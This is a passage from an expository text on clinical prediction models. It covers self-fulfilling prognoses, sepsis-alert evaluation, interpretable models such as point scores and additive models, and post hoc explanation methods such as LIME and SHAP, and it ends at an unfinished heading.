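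People usually call a prediction like this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) define the term more technically, by the model's measured performance. They call a model and its treatment threshold self-fulfilling if the model's AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it to decide whom to treat. They call the pair harmful if any group of patients has worse outcomes on average than under the previous treatment policy. A model can meet either definition without meeting the other.

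Their main result is that some models meet both. In their example, a hospital wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

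The following numbers are invented. The hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones.

| Policy | Slow-growing: survive | Fast-growing: survive | Total deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours only | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 120 | 0.71 |

The AUROC is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly when each survivor is paired with each patient who died, with ties counting as half. Under the old policy there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 60 × 60 = 3,600 of them correctly, because the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one. Another 4,800 are ties, because both patients had the same kind of tumour. The AUROC is therefore (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60. Under the new policy there are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs,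 of which 4,800 are correct and 4,000 are ties, so the AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600 = 0.71. The model looks better because 20 more of the patients it ranked lower died under the new policy.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors then reserve treatment for patients with a good forecast, and the treatment does not reduce any group's chance of survival, the AUROC cannot fall. The new policy does harm if everyone used to get the treatment and the group that loses it was benefiting. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was beforehand, so even excellent external validation cannot rule out harm of this kind.

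A falling AUROC can likewise be good news. Suppose the hospital had treated no one at first, then used the model to find the patients at highest risk of death and gave them radiotherapy. Survival in the fast-growing group would rise from 20 to 40, and the AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. In the setting van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, what a change in AUROC means depends on the old policy and on whom doctors now treat:

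| Before the model, doctors treated | With the model, they treat | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

They propose this for checking whether a model that a hospital has already adopted without proper evaluation has caused harm. They do not recommend it for new models.

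A calibration check would give more warning in the radiotherapy case. A model calibrated on the old data would predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. However, a policy that saved lives would also worsen calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated before doctors used it stays calibrated afterwards only if, for each group, treatment did not change or the change did not affect outcomes. Good calibration both before and after is therefore a sign that the model has not improved anyone's treatment, yet hospitals and regulators tend to treat stable performance as reassuring.

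Updating the model on new data can hide the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital does not offer ECMO below 10%. Such patients die without it, and when developers retrain the model on these deaths, the predicted survival falls to 0%. The new model fits the data better, but nobody has learned whether ECMO would have saved any of these patients.

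How often this happens in real hospitals is unclear. van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, but they used no patient data. The conditions for it do exist. For example, doctors use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating small cell lung cancer patients who have a poor outlook.

Coma after cardiac arrest is probably the clearest real case, although the predictions usually come from doctors and test results rather than AI. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* reports that these patients most often die because treatment is withdrawn in response to a poor predicted outcome. Some evidence suggests that such predictions can be too pessimistic in severe brain injury more generally. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in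 patients with severe acquired brain injuries* reports cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patients recovered well.

By contrast, *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation after cardiac arrest* describes a centre that found no unexpected late recoveries among patients whose treatment continued despite poor prognostic findings. This centre usually waited at least seven days before deciding whether to continue treatment, so its results may not apply to hospitals that decide sooner. The patients it kept treating may also have differed from those it stopped treating.

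Researchers can reduce the problem by studying places where law, culture or religion keeps doctors from withdrawing treatment. They can also study patients whose treatment continued, as Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) did in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*. Developers can also leave the affected deaths out of the training data. *Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings* trained a model only on patients who survived, so that it would not copy doctors' mistaken decisions to withdraw treatment. But the model then learns nothing directly about the patients who died, for whom the forecast mattered most.

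A more general fix is to predict what would happen under each treatment option. For the radiotherapy patients, such a model would give 40% survival with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for slow-growing ones. The hospital would see that it should treat the fast-growing tumours and spare the other patients the side effects. However, it used to treat everyone, so its records contain no untreated patients from whom to estimate survival without treatment. The best data would come from a randomised trial of radiotherapy. A cluster-randomised trial of the original model would also have exposed the harm, because more patients would have died in the hospitals that used it.

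### When the data reflect what doctors already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics. If a model uses these orders as predictors, they raise its score. If the patient later meets the criteria for sepsis, the high score counts as a correct forecast. The forecast may well have been correct, but it gave the doctor no new information.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much this affected the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The model produced a new score every 20 minutes. They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the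 blood in severe sepsis, as signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is slightly worse than guessing. The positive predictive value of 5% is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations with sepsis, so an alert at that stage was nearly useless. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria, so an evaluation that included predictions until the criteria were met would have credited the model with many cases that doctors had already spotted.

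Some of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 also occurs because earlier predictions are harder, as there is less information about the patient. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on doctors' suspicions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model lost 0.15 and the simple model 0.09, so perhaps only the remaining 0.06 comes from that reliance. Whatever the cause, the Epic model could not identify patients before their doctors did. The study covered one medical centre, although evaluations elsewhere have also found this version weak.

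The Epic model in this study was a form of logistic regression, so its failure was not due to complexity. Its secrecy may have made the reason harder to find. Kamran and colleagues suspect that using antibiotics as a predictor contributed to the failure, and anyone who could see the list of predictors might have raised that concern before the model was in use.

The outcome itself can also reflect doctors' suspicions. Sepsis has no single test, so researchers use definitions that a computer can apply to medical records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic model under three of these definitions. This version is an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital system trains on its own patients. They ran it silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts.

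| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

For the same model and the same patients, more than twice as many visits counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1. An alert could therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another, even with the patient's full record available. Sepsis-3 and Adult Sepsis Event use cultures and antibiotics as evidence of infection. If a doctor ignores a correct warning and orders neither, the patient may never meet the definition, and the alert will count as a false alarm.

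Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and got a more favourable result. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics hardly changed the AUROC under any definition of sepsis, but excluding those made after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75 for Sepsis-3. This drop matters because lactate was the most common first sign in the Michigan study that doctors suspected sepsis. However, the drop is not clear evidence that the model relies on doctors' suspicions, because a measure that summarises positive predictive value and sensitivity across thresholds improved at the same time. The second version of the model seems much better at finding patients early, but the two studies used different hospitals and definitions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

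An alert that comes before the onset of sepsis may still come too late to help. The second version gave a median warning of 3.4 hours before onset as Sepsis-3 defines it, at a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) asked 153 clinicians to read eight real cases and say when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Eight cases are a small sample, and clinicians reading them may be more alert to sepsis than those on a busy ward. But if the figure is roughly right, a model could predict Sepsis-3 onset accurately and still alert doctors hours after they should have started treatment.

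Researchers can repair much of this by excluding predictions made after the first sign of suspicion and by reporting results under several definitions. Neither step fixes a model trained to predict the wrong moment. Weissman and colleagues recommend predicting outcomes that match the decision at the bedside, which for sepsis would mean predicting when a patient should start antibiotics. That would make the model more useful, but it would also make clinical judgement part of the outcome by design, and clinicians do not always agree on when to start treatment.

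## The case for models that people can read

A model with a good record can still harm patients, as the radiotherapy example showed, so hospitals have reason to look at how a model works as well as how often it has been right. They can do this most directly by using a model that people can read. The best-known argument for such models is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where the computer scientist Rudin (2018) holds that high-stakes decisions should use models that need no separate explanation.

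### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates a black box. If the imitation were perfect, a hospital could make its predictions with the explanation and would not need the black box. If the imitation is imperfect, the explanation misdescribes the black box for some patients, and clinicians cannot tell which, so she writes that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched the earlier sepsis model 90% of the time would misdescribe it for about 14 of the 135 patients the model flagged, if mismatches were as common among them as among other patients.

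An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs without describing how it works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those two. Other explanations are too incomplete to be much use. Rudin shows two almost identical saliency maps of one photograph, one giving the evidence that it shows a husky and the other the evidence that it shows a flute.

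The argument from imperfect imitation is strong against explanations meant to reproduce a whole model, but weaker against narrower ones. For example, "The model did not use this patient's temperature" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it may still be true, and a doctor could use it.

Rudin's conclusion also requires that readable models be accurate enough to replace black boxes. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and gives a reason to expect that they often don't. Many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, as the thousands of ovarian tumour models did. If there are many such models and they vary widely, some of them are probably simple. Rudin presents this as a theory, and only comparisons on real data can show how often it holds.

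Rudin proposes two possible rules for regulators. The stricter rule would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both would put the burden of proof on the seller. She thinks a policy like this is needed because a company can charge for each use of a secret model but would struggle to charge for a score that anyone can copy onto a card.

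### Point scores and rule lists

A point score is the most familiar readable model in medicine. For example, a hypothetical score for an inpatient's risk of sepsis gives 2 points for age over 65, 2 for high lactate and 1 for low blood pressure. If s is the total, the risk is 1/(1 + e^(4−s)), where e is about 2.72.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

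Each extra point multiplies the odds of sepsis by e (about 2.72). A nurse can work out a patient's risk from the table alone, and anyone can see which facts produced it.

Doctors have traditionally built such scores by hand or by rounding the weights of a regression, which Rudin says tends to make them less accurate. A program called RiskSLIM searches directly for the best whole-number points. It allows each predictor from −10 to 10 points and looks for the combination that minimizes the sum of the prediction error and a penalty for each predictor used. With ten predictors there are 21^10 combinations, or about 17 trillion, so the program uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without checking each one. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before using RiskSLIM.

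A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a reader follows from the top until one applies. A sepsis list might flag patients with high lactate and low blood pressure, then any remaining patients over 80 with a fever, and no one else. The CORELS program finds the best list by a similar trade-off between errors and length. If the penalty is 0.01 per rule, it adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

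Short models are also less prone to clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information. If staff enter 1% of items wrongly, about 73% of its forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a score with three items. Hospital software that copies data automatically avoids typing errors, but a loose sensor or a mislabelled blood sample can still make an input wrong.

### Additive models

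A point score treats everyone over 65 alike. An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each variable, so the risk can rise slowly through middle age and faster later on. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event. If p is the risk and x₁, x₂ and so on are the patient's values, the model is:

log(p/(1−p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + chosen pair terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

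Here b is the baseline, each f is a curve that a reader can look at, and each pair term is a heat map showing how two variables act together. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built a model of this kind to predict death from pneumonia. Their method fits the single-variable curves first, then looks for pairs of variables that help explain what the curves leave unexplained. The 46 variables form 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model used 10 of them. One of those 10 showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients.

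In the pneumonia model, being 86 adds about 0.35 to the log-odds of death, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the baseline is −2.2, a 10% risk, and the patient's other values cancel out, the total is −0.85, a 30% risk. The doctor can see that the fever contributed about three times as much as age.

This is harder with a large model. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with a model that had 3,956 variables and more than 4,000 terms. No one could study that many terms, so they sorted them by how much each contributed to a given patient's risk. For one patient whose predicted risk was 93%, the top four terms were all counts of earlier hospital stays. A doctor can follow the main reasons for that prediction, but an error in a term that rarely matters could stay hidden.

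### Pneumonia and asthma

Caruana and colleagues recount the best-known example of the value of reading a model, a pneumonia project from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried. They also tried a method that learned readable rules, and on one dataset it learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

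The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. People with asthma also often seek care sooner, as Caruana (2017) notes in a later talk. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home because earlier ones had done well in intensive care. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since asthma would have predicted survival among those patients too.

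The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma variable or retraining without asthma patients, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For instance, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

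The readable models made the same mistake as the black box, though people sometimes describe it as a black box's mistake, as Padmanabhan and colleagues do. Interpretability allowed people to find and correct the error, but did not prevent it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from the project, and it also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They explain that an expert can correct this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not push predictions up or down overall. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care, and would edit both terms if further investigation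 confirmed it.

Reading the curves also revealed oddities in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff apparently treated such rates as normal and entered zero, as they did for 91% of patients. Patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. A sepsis model can pick up doctors' suspicions in the same way, but in this model anyone looking at the curve could see the effect.

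Correcting a fault in a model is less reliable than finding it. Deleting the asthma term makes asthma irrelevant to the predicted risk, but Caruana and colleagues say that people with asthma are at much higher risk if they are not hospitalised. An expert who redraws the curve has to guess how much higher, because hospitals usually admitted these patients and the records therefore can't show it. Part of the misleading pattern may also remain in related variables, such as wheezing. The edited model may score slightly worse on the old data, even though it is safer, because it no longer uses something that predicted survival in that data.

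### Readable models for images

Readers cannot make sense of a list of weighted pixels, so models for scans need a different approach. Rudin describes prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with prototypes, typical parts of training images that the network learns during training. The network measures how closely each part resembles each prototype, multiplies the similarities by weights and adds the results. Suppose the edge of a breast mass scores 0.9 for similarity to a spiky prototype with a weight of 2, and 0.1 for similarity to a smooth prototype with a weight of −2. The evidence for cancer is then 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6.

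Barnett and colleagues built such a network for mammograms in 2021, and Grote uses it as a case study. Radiologists marked the edges of masses on some of the training images, and the training process penalised the network for relying on anything else. The network highlights the region it used and estimates the probability of cancer by comparing that region with the edges of masses in its training images.

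Rudin stresses that the model actually computes its prediction from these comparisons, rather than adding them later as an explanation. That is true of the final sum, but a deep network still produces the similarity score of 0.9, and the prototypes don't show which features it based that score on. A radiologist may think that two edges match because both are spiky, when the network matched them because both are bright.

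Another approach is to predict named clinical concepts first. In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores the image for concepts such as "irregular edge" or "calcium deposits", and a simple model then calculates the risk from those scores alone. Suppose the log-odds of cancer are −3 + 3 × (irregular edge) + 2 × (calcium deposits), and the network scores a mass 0.9 for irregular edge and 0.2 for calcium deposits. The log-odds are then 0.1, which is a risk of 52%. If a radiologist looks again, finds the edge smooth and changes its score to 0, the risk falls to 7%. The radiologist can therefore check the concepts that led to a forecast of cancer, though not the forecast itself.

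The check works only if the scores mean what their names suggest. If the developers train both parts together to predict cancer, the network can use the concept scores to pass on other information, a problem known as leakage. For example, it might give irregular edges a score of 0.70 on images from one hospital and 0.95 on images from another where cancer was more common. A radiologist would agree that the edge was irregular in either image, but the difference adds 0.75 to the log-odds, which roughly doubles the predicted odds of cancer because of where the woman had her scan.

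Developers can reduce leakage by training the first network only to match radiologists' labels, and by converting each score to yes or no before the second step. The conversion may also discard useful information, such as how irregular an edge is. Scores that predict cancer better than the radiologists' labels for the same concepts are a warning sign of leakage. The extra information in the scores might be a finer measure of the concept or might be unrelated to it, so the developers would have to investigate.

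A rule can also be written in a readable form without meaning anything to a doctor. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on patient records and extracted rules from the networks' internal numbers, such as "if z₃ is above 0.52, predict severe disease". To make these rules useful to a doctor, they found which clinical measurements most influenced each internal number and fitted a new rule to those measurements. In a heart disease dataset of 303 patients, this reduced the average AUROC from 0.98 to 0.72. The translated rules are readable, but they are new models and do not describe what the networks computed. This is close to the choice Rudin describes, where people can use the readable substitute as a model in its own right but should not treat it as a faithful explanation.

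### Language models that write rules

Rudin admits that interpretable models can take a lot of expert work to build. In 2026, several groups reduced that work by having language models draft the rules. People can read these rules even if the language model that drafted them is opaque.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that writes short checklists in which each item is worth one point. A language model proposes rules after seeing summary statistics but no individual patient records. An ordinary program tests each rule on patient data and rejects it if it predicts poorly or picks out nearly the same patients as an earlier rule. Another language model removes rules that make no medical sense, and a third combines the rest into checklists, which the program also tests.

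One of its checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. It uses FEV1, the amount of air a person can breathe out in one second, as a percentage of the expected amount. A patient with two or more points is at high risk.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV1 has fallen by at least 15% from its best in five years | 1 |
| FEV1 is 50% or less | 1 |
| FEV1 is 30% or less | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 1 |

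A reader can work out some of the checklist's consequences without a computer. Anyone with an FEV1 of 30% or less gets two points, which is enough to be classified as high risk, so the checklist covers every patient identified by an older rule of thumb that used an FEV1 below 30% alone. The item on antibiotics is more questionable because it depends on what doctors chose to prescribe as well as how ill the patient was. A hospital that treats infections more readily may therefore classify more of its patients as high risk.

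Plausible rules from a language model are not enough without tests on patient data. Across eight prediction tasks, AgentScore had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for a language model that wrote checklists without the tests. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also warn that the system can miss patterns the language model would not propose, and can learn biases in past care.

In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write a prediction rule as a short computer program. The model is given examples of the program's errors and repeatedly revises the program, and the system keeps the version that performs best on a separate group of patients. In one case, the first version correctly identified about 95% of the patients who had the outcome but only about 15% of those who didn't. After nine revisions, the program was much better balanced. The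 system saves every version, so an auditor can see what changed and the reason given for each change.

The language model also adds a comment to each branch of the program, giving the medical reason for it. Automatic checks confirm that the code loads and has no obvious faults, but not that these reasons are correct. A reader should therefore rely on the code, which determines the prediction, and treat each comment as a claim to check.

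*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) applies the idea to existing clinical guidelines. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped turn each guideline into code, which the researchers tested, reviewed by hand and then froze. For each patient, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the medical notes, and the frozen code applies the guideline to them. The same facts always lead to the same decision by the same steps. How the model extracts the facts remains opaque, but a doctor can compare them with the notes, which is much easier than checking a forecast.

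### Whether a less accurate model can be better for patients

Some philosophers think that choosing a less accurate model because it is readable puts patients at risk. Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could also be a lethal prejudice. They thought post hoc explanations too approximate and incomplete to settle the dispute, though Hatherley later co-wrote the defence of such explanations cited earlier.

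Supporters of readable models mainly argue that a prediction helps patients only through what doctors do with it. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people often reject advice from software even when following it would give better results, especially if they are experts, have seen the software make a mistake or find it opaque. Suppose 100 patients have a treatable condition. An opaque model detects 90 of them, but doctors act on only 60% of its correct warnings, so 54 get treatment. A readable model detects 80, and doctors act on 75% of its correct warnings, so 60 get treatment. In this example, the less accurate model does more good as long as doctors act on more than 67.5% of its correct warnings.

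These percentages are invented, and the argument depends on them. If doctors also acted on more of the readable model's false alarms, the benefit could disappear. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard claim only that a less accurate model may do better in some cases, and do not point to a hospital where this has happened. They also cite a study suggesting that the public may see things differently. Members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

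They also argue that accuracy is not always what doctors want most. In an interview study, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas and leave the judgment to them. But this example does little to support the case for interpretable models, because an opaque model could point out those areas just as well if the pathologist can examine them directly.

Grote also prefers interpretable models, with some conditions. He thinks opacity matters when it prevents people from judging whether a model will work in new settings, or from combining its output sensibly with their own judgement. He distinguishes strong interpretability, which uses simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from moderate interpretability, which builds readable parts into a deep network. He doubts that simple models can replace deep networks where deep networks do extremely well, as they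 do on many images, and recommends moderate interpretability in those cases. Besides prototype networks, he discusses BagNets, which score small patches of an image separately and then add up the scores, so that people can see how much each patch contributed.

His preference rests partly on a value judgement. For medicine, he would choose a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily over one that performs superbly in some conditions but can fail badly in others. He accepts that new evidence on accuracy could change that choice. He also notes that nobody had shown that the mammography network reduced diagnostic errors, or compared it with an unrestricted deep network. The approach may also be hard to extend to diseases that doctors understand poorly, because there are no agreed signs to build in.

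Grote's distinction shows a tension in Rudin's position. She has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but she counts prototype networks as interpretable. This broad definition makes her claim easier to defend for images. But doctors cannot recalculate a prototype network's similarity scores, so they lose part of the appeal of a point score, which is that they can recalculate every step.

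### What reading a model can and cannot check

Readable models help in disagreements like the one described earlier, in which a doctor thought a man recovering from an operation looked well despite a sepsis alert. Suppose the invented point score gives him 2 points for age and 2 for lactate, a risk of 50%. If his doctor finds that the lactate result belongs to another patient and his own is normal, his risk falls to 12%. If the result is his, the doctor can see that the score already accounts for his normal blood pressure, which is therefore no reason to lower the estimate below 50%. His temperature is not in the score, so a normal reading is new information. Rudin makes the same point about judges, who may not realise that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is.

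The doctor can also ask whether the rule fits medical knowledge. Age, high lactate and low blood pressure are all plausible signs of danger. This check caught the asthma error, but it is better at catching an effect in the wrong direction than one of the wrong size. If the formula had 6 in place of 4, the score would have the same items and points and would rank patients identically, but the predicted risk for a patient with all 5 points would be 27% instead of 73%. The doctor would need the outcomes of many patients to tell which version is right.

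Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard distinguish explanation, which describes how a judgement came about, from justification, which shows that it is a good one. They use this distinction to argue against post hoc explanations, but it applies to readable models too. The doctor can follow exactly how the man got 4 points without learning whether 4 points should mean a 50% risk of sepsis. So an interpretable model still needs a record of tested performance. Even if the risk is well calibrated, half the patients with this score will develop sepsis, and the doctor can't tell from the score whether the man will be one of them.

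How people interpret a model also depends on what they already know, and a doctor who knows a lot about pneumonia could invent a convincing explanation for almost any curve. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumped at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump. They suggest that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though it might also be an artefact of the model. They warn that clear curves tempt people to infer causes from correlations.

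The most dangerous errors are therefore those that look sensible. Asthma stood out because doctors knew it should not protect anyone from pneumonia. High lactate in a sepsis score would seem reasonable, but the score might then partly repeat what doctors already suspected. Any oncologist could have read the radiotherapy model described earlier and found nothing wrong, because the harm came from how the hospital used the model's forecasts.

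## The case for explaining opaque models after the fact

A hospital cannot always replace an opaque model with an interpretable one. Its sepsis alert may come with its record system, or the hospital may doubt that a simpler model would read scans as accurately. Post hoc explanations let the hospital keep the opaque model and still give doctors some account of each output. Defenders accept that these explanations leave out much of what the model computed, but argue that a partial account can still help a doctor who knows what it covers.

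### Local surrogates and Shapley values

Suppose an opaque model gives a patient with high lactate and a fast pulse a 40% risk of sepsis. Running the model on altered versions of his record shows what risk it would have predicted without the high lactate, the fast pulse, or both.

| | Normal pulse | Fast pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate | 5% | 10% |
| High lactate | 15% | 40% |

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates the opaque one for inputs close to a particular patient's. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known way to build one. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, usually by removing findings at random, and runs the opaque model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few findings to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more, and shows the doctor the weight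 of each finding. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

The sepsis patient has only two findings, so there are four versions of his record. If a version missing one finding gets half the weight of the original, and the version missing both gets a quarter, the best-fitting sum is −3.9% plus 23.3 points for high lactate and 18.3 for a fast pulse. This gives the patient a risk of about 38%, close to the model's 40%. But it gives someone with neither finding a risk below zero, whereas the model gives 5%.

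LIME allows such errors because it is designed only for local fidelity, a good match to the model near the patient in question. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may match badly even there if the model's behaviour is complicated enough. They suggest measuring the mismatch and showing it to the user.

SHAP divides up the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline, normally the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. The method adds the patient's findings one at a time, notes how much each changes the risk, and averages the changes over every possible order. If the baseline in the example is 5%, the calculation is:

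| Order | High lactate adds | Fast pulse adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then pulse | 15 − 5 = 10 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Pulse, then lactate | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

Lactate therefore gets 20 points of credit and pulse 15, and 5 + 20 + 15 = 40. With M findings, the credit for finding i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other findings, |S| is the number of findings in the set, and f(S) is the predicted risk when the model has only those findings. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the findings in S come before i.

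Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to assign credits that meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the prediction, and a missing finding must get no credit. If the model changes so that a finding raises the risk by at least as much as before in every combination, its credit must not fall.

This result does not specify what it means for a model to "have" only some of the findings. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill the gaps. It often substitutes other patients' values, as if the findings were unrelated, and averages the model's outputs. This can mean running the model on impossible patients, such as one whose diastolic blood pressure is higher than their systolic. The exact calculation also grows quickly with the number of findings. Ten findings form 1,024 sets, but 40 form about a trillion, so the software usually estimates the credits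 from a sample or uses a shortcut.

The credits add up to 40% whether or not 40% is the right risk. If only 15 in 100 such patients developed sepsis, the credits would still be 20 and 15. They also don't show how the findings act together. A different model that always added 20 points for high lactate and 15 for a fast pulse would get the same explanation for this patient, but it would give a patient with high lactate alone a risk of 25% rather than the first model's 15%.

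### Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version based on gradients. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the network's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a popular variant that uses the network's last convolutional layer, by which point the network has combined pixels into larger patterns. In one common design, this layer represents an image of 224 by 224 pixels as a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM weights the patterns in each cell by their effect on the score, so it highlights broad regions instead of scattered pixels.

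A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The software searches for the record closest to the original that produces the desired result. If the hospital in the example sends an alert at 30%, either of two changes would have prevented the alert. The patient's risk would have been 10% with normal lactate and 15% with a normal pulse. Which of these explanations the doctor sees depends on how the software measures closeness.

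Wachter and colleagues discuss using counterfactuals to understand a decision, contest it, and alter future decisions. Contesting an alert is probably the most useful of these in a hospital. If the lactate result turns out to belong to another patient, the doctor knows from the counterfactual that the alert depended on it.

### The defence

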